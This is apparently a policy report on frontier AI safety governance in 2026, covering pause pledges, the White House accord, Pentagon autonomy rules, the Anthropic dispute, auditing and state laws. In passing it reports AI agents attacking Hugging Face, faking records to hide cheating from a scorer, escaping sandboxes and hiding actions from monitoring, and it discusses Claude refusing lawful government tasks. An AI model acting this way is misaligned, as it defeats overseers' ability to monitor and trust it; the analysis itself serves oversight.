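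These grades depend on the panel's opinions. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The institute also isn't neutral in the debate. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. Still, the four companies that appear in both assessments rank in nearly the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap the top two places.

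### The promise to pause

Stopping development is likely to be the most expensive thing a frontier safety policy can require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

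Anthropic revises this policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, and the February rewrite was the first of the last five. Revisions can be improvements, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with having a comparatively detailed policy and committing to outside audits. But METR used Anthropic's older version 2.2 when it counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, so that count may now be too high.

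The institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to restore its commitment.

The argument for the change is serious. A company that pauses alone faces the same disadvantage as one that adopts a costly safeguard alone, and it may also let a less careful rival take the lead. The public could then be in more danger than if the careful company had carried on.

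A conditional pledge may never require a company to act. If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, both can keep the promise forever without pausing, because neither has to go first. The institute also found this problem in the companies' public statements. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. None has specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

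Another weakness of a condition about having a lead is that the company judges its own lead. A developer that wants to continue can always point to a rival that seems close behind.

### What the companies did pause

Within months of these changes, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The details of OpenAI's September pause come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the table, reinforcement learning means training that rewards a model for good results.

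| Pause | What stopped | How long | Did an earlier rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Arguably |
| Anthropic, summer | External tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Apparently not |
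| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Arguably |

OpenAI's pause in August came closest to an if-then commitment being carried out. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so work without them had to stop. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier, so the company might well have paused even without a framework. The framework also doesn't say that a pause should last two weeks.

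The September pause followed the escape past a network filter on 20 September, which a configuration error had made possible. The framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so an escape doesn't in itself cross one. But it is good evidence that the safeguards on a Critical model are inadequate, so the rule arguably applied. OpenAI still had to decide for itself when it was safe to restart.

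Before resuming training, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

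The September pause was therefore real, and OpenAI used it to find and fix serious problems. Outsiders could not object before the pause ended, because they learned of the restart three weeks after it happened.

Anthropic's summer pause came about six months after it dropped its pledge, so a company can evidently stop without a rule that requires it. The pauses also cost the companies fairly little, since all three affected training, testing or internal use and none took a product away from paying customers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it more, although thezvi was already reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in early December in the weekly newsletter *AI #197*.

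These cases suggest that incidents did more than policies to make companies stop. It is somewhat reassuring that the companies reacted to danger, but reacting to incidents helps less when a model's first serious incident is a catastrophe, which is the case that if-then rules were supposed to cover.

### From voluntary practice to law

Supporters can argue that voluntary rules are mainly useful for working out what a law should contain, and that judging them as promises overlooks this. Companies began to publish frontier safety policies in September 2023. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company endorsed the law partly because it left developers flexibility in how to carry out their safety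 measures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has also borrowed the idea of capability thresholds from company policies, and calls on signatories to make them measurable.

The history of state bills supports this view. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones did not. SB 53, which became law, and the more demanding SB 1047, which did not, fit this pattern.

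Congress may be starting to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up compulsory evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which started as a voluntary scheme in June.

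Legislators who copy what companies already do will copy the parts that companies find tolerable. SB 53 also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, because it lets each company decide what to promise but can make breaking a promise illegal. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but there is no evidence that the law was the reason. Anthropic had already issued a separate framework for complying with the law, so California might not have been able to enforce a pledge that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

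Axios concluded from the July grades that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The strongest of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would almost at once give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

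Each view of voluntary rules seems right about some of the rules. Testing and reporting spread among companies and were then written into law. Companies weakened their promises to stop as those promises became more likely to matter, and no law has yet replaced them. Legislators can draw on company policies to define dangerous capabilities, but they will probably have to write the duty to stop from scratch.

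### The White House accord

The newest voluntary rules are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The whole text fits on one page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

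Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

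The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some respects. Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, suit the companies making them and be verifiable by the public. The accord covers six companies with similar businesses and includes an outside check, which the 2023 version lacked. It is less precise about what the check involves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to work out standards themselves. None of the four layers specifies when a company must stop training or withhold a model. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments and have frontier safety policies, did not sign the accord.

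The accord had no timetable for several weeks. On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies and agreed some dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will introduce the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

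The companies had therefore neither met nor missed a deadline by early December. The White House has announced no penalty for being late. Its statement also doesn't commit the companies to publish what their auditors find, so anyone scoring compliance with the accord in 2027 may have to guess, as Wang and colleagues did, whether a company that publishes nothing has kept its word.

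## What rules do militaries set for AI, and can they spread them?

A military can impose a safety rule on its own forces without a law or a supplier's promise, because it can order them to follow the rule and discipline those who don't. Since November 2012, the United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has had a rule for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued it as Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

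In January 2023, the Department of Defense replaced its directive on autonomy in weapons with a longer version. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A drone that searches for missile launchers and attacks any it finds would qualify. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as when a pilot fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft.

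The directive bans neither kind. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Department's policy, and the 2023 version doesn't require a human in the loop either. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officers could reasonably disagree about what is appropriate under this standard.

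The 2023 text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Department has issued a new version.

### A limit on time and area

A more precise rule in the directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The rule combines a bounded task with a shutoff condition. Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the 2012 version limited only the time. The 2023 version added the area and allowed for other constraints.

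Tighter limits on the area and duration of a drone's search can make a mission much safer, even if its software gets no better at recognising trucks. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search 25 square kilometres for missile launchers for 40 minutes. It sees 50 trucks, and its software mistakes one truck in 10,000 for a launcher. The chance that it mistakes any of them for a launcher is about one in 200. If a fleet of these drones searched 2,500 square kilometres for 24 hours, in equally heavy traffic, it would see 180,000 trucks and mistake about 18 of them for launchers.

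These limits do little to protect a truck driver inside the area, since the drone needs only seconds to attack. A four-hour timer on a coding agent has the same weakness. The directive therefore also requires senior officials to verify, for most autonomous weapons, that the design and planned use account for risks to people and things that aren't targets.

If the drone has found nothing after 40 minutes, it can request more time from the operator, but if the enemy is jamming its radio, it has to end the engagement. The directive doesn't specify where an armed drone should go next, so somebody has to decide that beforehand, as the makers of high-risk systems must under the European requirement for a safe stop.

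The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends to search a whole province for a week could comply by setting a one-week limit. In effect, the Department sets a standard and each commander turns it into a rule for one mission. This makes sense because no single limit would suit both a torpedo and a drone, but it lets the commander decide how strict the limit is.

Scharre points out that the 2023 wording is softer in one respect. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave as required, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

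### Keeping the ability to deactivate

In February 2020 the Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the directive applies them to weapons. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive also requires a weapon's controls to show trained operators the weapon's status and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

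An operator can't deactivate a distant weapon without a working communications link, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. The limit on time and area is a useful backup because a weapon can apply it without a link.

The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so the Department could use agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face to attack an enemy's network without the directive's senior review. The 2020 principles would still apply, since they cover the Department's AI generally.

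Software that recommends targets is a harder case. A program might send an officer a new target every ten seconds, and the officer might approve nearly all of them. The weapons that then fire could count as semi-autonomous because a person selected each target, even though the program did most of the selecting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Department should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

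### Review, testing and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting them into operational use.

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgement and limits time and area; plans for testing exist; lawyers have done a preliminary review |
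| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | The weapon has passed realistic tests; operators can understand and deactivate it; lawyers have completed their review |

The tests have to include an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, it needs a new review. Repeated reviews could become a heavy burden for weapons built on commercial AI models, because developers often release new versions within months. The Department could avoid some reviews by deciding that an update isn't substantial, but somebody would have to test the update to determine that.

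Some weapons are exempt from senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment, as long as an operator supervises them and can intervene. An attack may leave no time for a person to approve each shot.

Once officials approve a weapon, commanders must use it as approved and in accordance with the law of war. The directive sets no penalties, but the armed forces can already punish people who disobey orders.

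In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The requirement to limit time and area still applies, but senior officials no longer verify that the weapon meets it. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers.

Outsiders can check very little of this review process. The reviewers and their advisory working group are all part of the government. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limits on waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

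The Department has good reason to keep secret how long a weapon will search and what it will do when jammed, but it could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, rejected and waived through. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. The revised directive imposed no major new limits, and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 valued it mainly for making the approval process easier to follow.

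### Pressure for more autonomy

Trump's memorandum directs the Department to ensure that the new version respects the chain of command and fits a policy of faster adoption, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum contains no new wording for the directive, so it leaves open whether the new version will keep the limit on time and area.

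In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't conflict with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future. But the directive would permit that future, as long as the weapons passed review.

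### Other militaries

A British defence publication of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", and the wider doctrine uses the phrase "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. "Oversight" may require less than the American "judgment", because a person can oversee a weapon without deciding anything unless it goes wrong. But an American commander could argue that they exercised judgement at launch. All these phrases are standards, and they are harder to check than a limit of 40 minutes and 25 square kilometres.

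In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy to spread its approach. The declaration includes a version of the "governable" principle, but it isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections, so a state's endorsement is weak evidence of how its weapons work. A binding treaty isn't imminent. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that a United Nations conference in November 2026 agreed only to two more years of talks.

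### What suppliers have to accept

A military can also spread rules by refusing to buy from companies that don't follow them. Some of the Pentagon's recent purchasing rules would be good safety practice anywhere. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for safety or security. Teams must record which models and versions they used. AI service providers must let officials audit and monitor use of their services, and must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data to train outside models.

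A supplier that builds audit access for the Pentagon could offer it to banks and hospitals at little extra cost. This is the most plausible way for military buying to improve commercial AI, although no one has yet measured how often it happens.

Trump's memorandum has a more mixed effect. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllable systems as ones that people can monitor and correct. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. A company can't materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

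The military therefore wants an off switch for itself but not for its supplier. This is reasonable, because a pilot could otherwise lose a navigation system mid-flight when a company suspends an account. But the developer may know more than the military about a fault in its model, and under these terms it couldn't withdraw the model on its own. Laws that require developers to be able to shut down their models, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, may need separate terms for military copies.

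Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. They can grant waivers for up to a year, and must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The 2023 directive doesn't require waivers for weapons to expire.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum removes guardrails on AI. But Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes its updated policies and effort to hire technical staff. Each is right about a different part of the text, since the memorandum orders both faster deployment and new methods of testing AI.

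### The dispute with Anthropic

When Trump signed the memorandum, the Department was already in court over limits that one supplier, Anthropic, had set. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Department wanted to use them for anything lawful. The talks failed, and in early March 2026 the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). People more often associate that label with foreign adversaries, and Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it.

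Anthropic's first limit was stricter than the Department's own directive, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review. The Department could argue that a supplier should not add its own rules to an existing review system. But Anthropic and others outside the government could not easily find out how well that system worked.

The government relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

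On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract.

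Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited supposed refusals by Claude to perform government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Much of this description could fit any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests and then updates it, so the ruling appears to give the Department wide discretion over which suppliers to exclude.

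The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. Other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

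In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic wins.

### Reliable for whom?

Militaries are arguably demanding customers for safety, because a commander who can't predict a weapon's behaviour has reason not to use it, and an error can kill the commander's own troops. The directive's testing rules reflect this. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon also described a programme that will expand or cut autonomous systems according to how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. But a drone could win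 a competition by hitting the most targets, and it would get credit for stopping at the edge of its area only if the judges scored that too.

The opposing argument is that militaries press suppliers to remove safety limits, and the Anthropic case is strong evidence for it. Both arguments can be true because a commander and a developer may disagree about what counts as a failure. Under the directive, failure includes a system's inability to perform as intended, and reducing the risk of failure doesn't mean never engaging targets. If Claude refuses a lawful task, the officer who needed it done will see a failure where Anthropic may see a working safeguard.

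Military buying is therefore likely to encourage controls that the customer operates, such as logs, audits and an off switch, and to discourage limits that stay under the developer's control. This matters for mandates because a usage restriction is one of the few safety rules that a developer can apply to a customer more powerful than itself.

The Pentagon's leverage depends on the supplier. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, a $200 million contract is 0.4% of annual revenue. The designation costs Anthropic more than losing the contract would, because defence contractors also have to certify that they don't use its models in their military work. Anthropic has kept fighting anyway. A small drone software company with no other large customer would find it much harder to refuse.

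The Department might face fewer such refusals if suppliers could trust it to follow its own rules. An independent inspector with a security clearance could confirm that each autonomous weapon had been reviewed and count the waivers, without publishing anything about how the weapons work. A developer would then have less reason to write its own ban into a contract. Inspections wouldn't resolve Anthropic's objection to domestic mass surveillance, because Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons.

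## How is a safety rule checked and enforced?

A government can't discipline an AI company as directly as an army disciplines its officers. Before it can punish a company, it needs a legal duty that covers what the company did, evidence of the breach, a body able to judge that evidence, a penalty, and officials willing to impose it.

A breach can slip through at the first step. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, lists four kinds:

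- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. (A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.)
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

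The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and fell far short of that scale of damage, so only the last kind could apply. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and some agents faked records to hide cheating from the scoring program. But the state would also have to prove that this deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably dispute that. In the bill's last weeks, legislators had narrowed parts of the definition so that some incidents count only if they cause actual harm.

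The later steps can also fail. Suppose each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time: the duty covers the breach, evidence reaches officials, they recognise it as a breach, and they act on it. The chance of a penalty is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If evidence reaches officials only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Doubling the chance that somebody reports the breach would then deter companies as much as doubling the fine.

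### What an auditor would need to see

Companies hold most of the evidence needed to check a safety rule, and much of it is secret for good reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine this private information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. It defines four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust a conclusion.

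| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, used through its ordinary interface with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, computing records, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
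| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full, every relevant decision, and continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of hardware and software, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

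A level 1 audit of OpenAI's models before July could have found that they were very good at hacking. It would probably not have found the agents' message board, because the auditor would have been testing a model rather than reading logs from OpenAI's internal tests. A level 2 auditor might have found the board in a sample of those logs. At level 3, the auditor could also have asked why staff let a flagged run continue on 27 June.

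Checking a sample can also miss errors. A level 2 auditor who read 100 random training episodes at Anthropic would almost certainly have found the larger of the errors that exposed its models' reasoning and missed the smaller one.

Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable in January 2026 and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Both levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditor, so a legislator who distrusts the companies can't yet rely on an audit to establish whether they follow a rule.

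The cost estimates are loose, but money doesn't look like the main obstacle. A level 3 audit at $5 million a year would cost 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a company with annual revenue of $47 billion takes in that much in under an hour. Access is harder to arrange, because an auditor who can examine a model's weights can also leak them. Auditors could work on the company's premises, or on monitored computers that let them run tests but not copy anything out. The arrangement should also keep the company from seeing the tests, because it could use them to train its next model to pass.

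If a company refuses without good reason to give auditors something they request, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its accounts.

An audit also goes out of date. If a developer changes its model every week, an auditor who spends three weeks on one version will report on a model the company has already replaced. Under the proposal, each certificate would name the version, safety settings and uses it covers, and would lapse if any of these changed materially. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. A strict threshold would keep auditors permanently busy with trivial updates, but a loose one would let a company make a dangerous model out of many small changes.

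Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. But they also suggest a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the US regulator of financial auditors.

### Evaluators who stay at the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for a long period and sees decisions as staff make them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to the practice, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

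After the July attack, METR and Redwood Research staff spent six days at OpenAI, a brief version of this arrangement. They reconstructed in detail what the agents had done, but it was too late to stop them. An embedded evaluator might have seen the 27 June warning when it arrived. That would have helped only if the evaluator could stop the run or tell somebody who could, so the terms of the job matter at least as much as working inside the company.

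Anthropic has published a proposal that would make developers of advanced models give independent evaluators the unredacted version of their latest risk report, access to their most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions. According to the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the evaluators would then publish a review that says whether they disagree with the company's main claims. They would have no veto, but they could publish any concerns, including about how the company treated them, as long as they protected trade secrets.

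Evaluators who stay at a company for a long time may grow to like their colleagues there and find it harder to write a damaging report about them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to a different power plant after some years for this reason. AI companies could rotate evaluators too, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

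Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. This pressure can affect a report even if the auditor takes no money from the company, because a company that controls the auditor's access can withdraw it if the auditor is too critical.

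Other industries partly address this problem by limiting how much an auditor may earn from one client. They often treat a client as a threat to the auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for such limits to work easily. If an auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord and earned the same amount from each, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The auditor would need ten equal clients to bring that share down to 10%.

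The supply of experts is also small, and many own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. They would also make people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. If the wait left too few experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. These compromises seem sensible while the field is young, but they should have an end date.

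A bigger change would be to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors. Brundage and colleagues require payment from another source at level 3. The experts who wrote the California report on AI safety suggest that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, CalMatters reports. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that the state uses to pay the auditors.

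If the state assigned auditors, they would depend on officials instead of on the companies they audit. A governor who wanted to hurt a particular developer could send it the harshest auditor on the list. The state could avoid most of this problem by choosing at random among licensed auditors with the right skills, and by requiring officials to publish a reason before they revoke an auditor's licence.

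### The laws in force and on the way

| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Consequence of a breach | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | State officials | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | None for developers; it sets standards for audits | A new state commission | Auditors can lose their registration, but missing a standard doesn't in itself make a developer liable | Commission originally due by 1 July 2027 |
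| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors | The state | An auditor can lose its place on the registry | Governor Newsom has brought it and SB 813 forward |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols, and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, with a yearly independent audit | An auditor that the developer hires | The attorney general can obtain the audit report, and the public sees a summary | Legislature passed it in May 2026 |
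| EU rules for general-purpose models | Document the model and summarise its training data; makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on market access | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must review their safety frameworks every year and publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change. Every three months or so, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This summary could be the most useful document of all, since the July attack began in an internal test,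 but the company writes it and nobody outside has to check it.

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required independent audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million in response to opponents. By July 2026, several California bills had proposed audits of AI systems, but none had become law with the audit requirement intact. Business groups objected to one of these bills, arguing that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no settled standards or credentials. The objection was reasonable, but few firms will train auditors for work that no law requires, so it could have remained true indefinitely.

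SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to avoid this problem by creating the auditors first. Under the July version of SB 813, the commission would write a minimum compliance standard, to test whether a system meets state law, and an advanced safety standard, to test whether it goes substantially further. Only an independent verification organisation could apply the advanced standard. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that seven commissioners could not know enough to write standards for everything from hospitals to banks. The commission can borrow standards from established bodies and set up working groups, which reduces that problem. But neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to hire an auditor.

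Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses whether the managers in charge of safety have the power to do their jobs. As under SB 53, a company that promises little will find it easier to comply. Developers also choose their own auditors, so auditors still have a reason to be lenient. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

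New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. It improves on SB 53 mainly by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and by creating a permanent office that can build up expertise. SB 53 allows 15 days, but developers must tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

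In Europe, the duty to assess and reduce serious risks is a standard, so a company could reasonably wonder how much work would satisfy it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the code or to meet the aims of its three chapters in another way. The code is voluntary, but a company that ignores it must do more to prove that it complies with the law.

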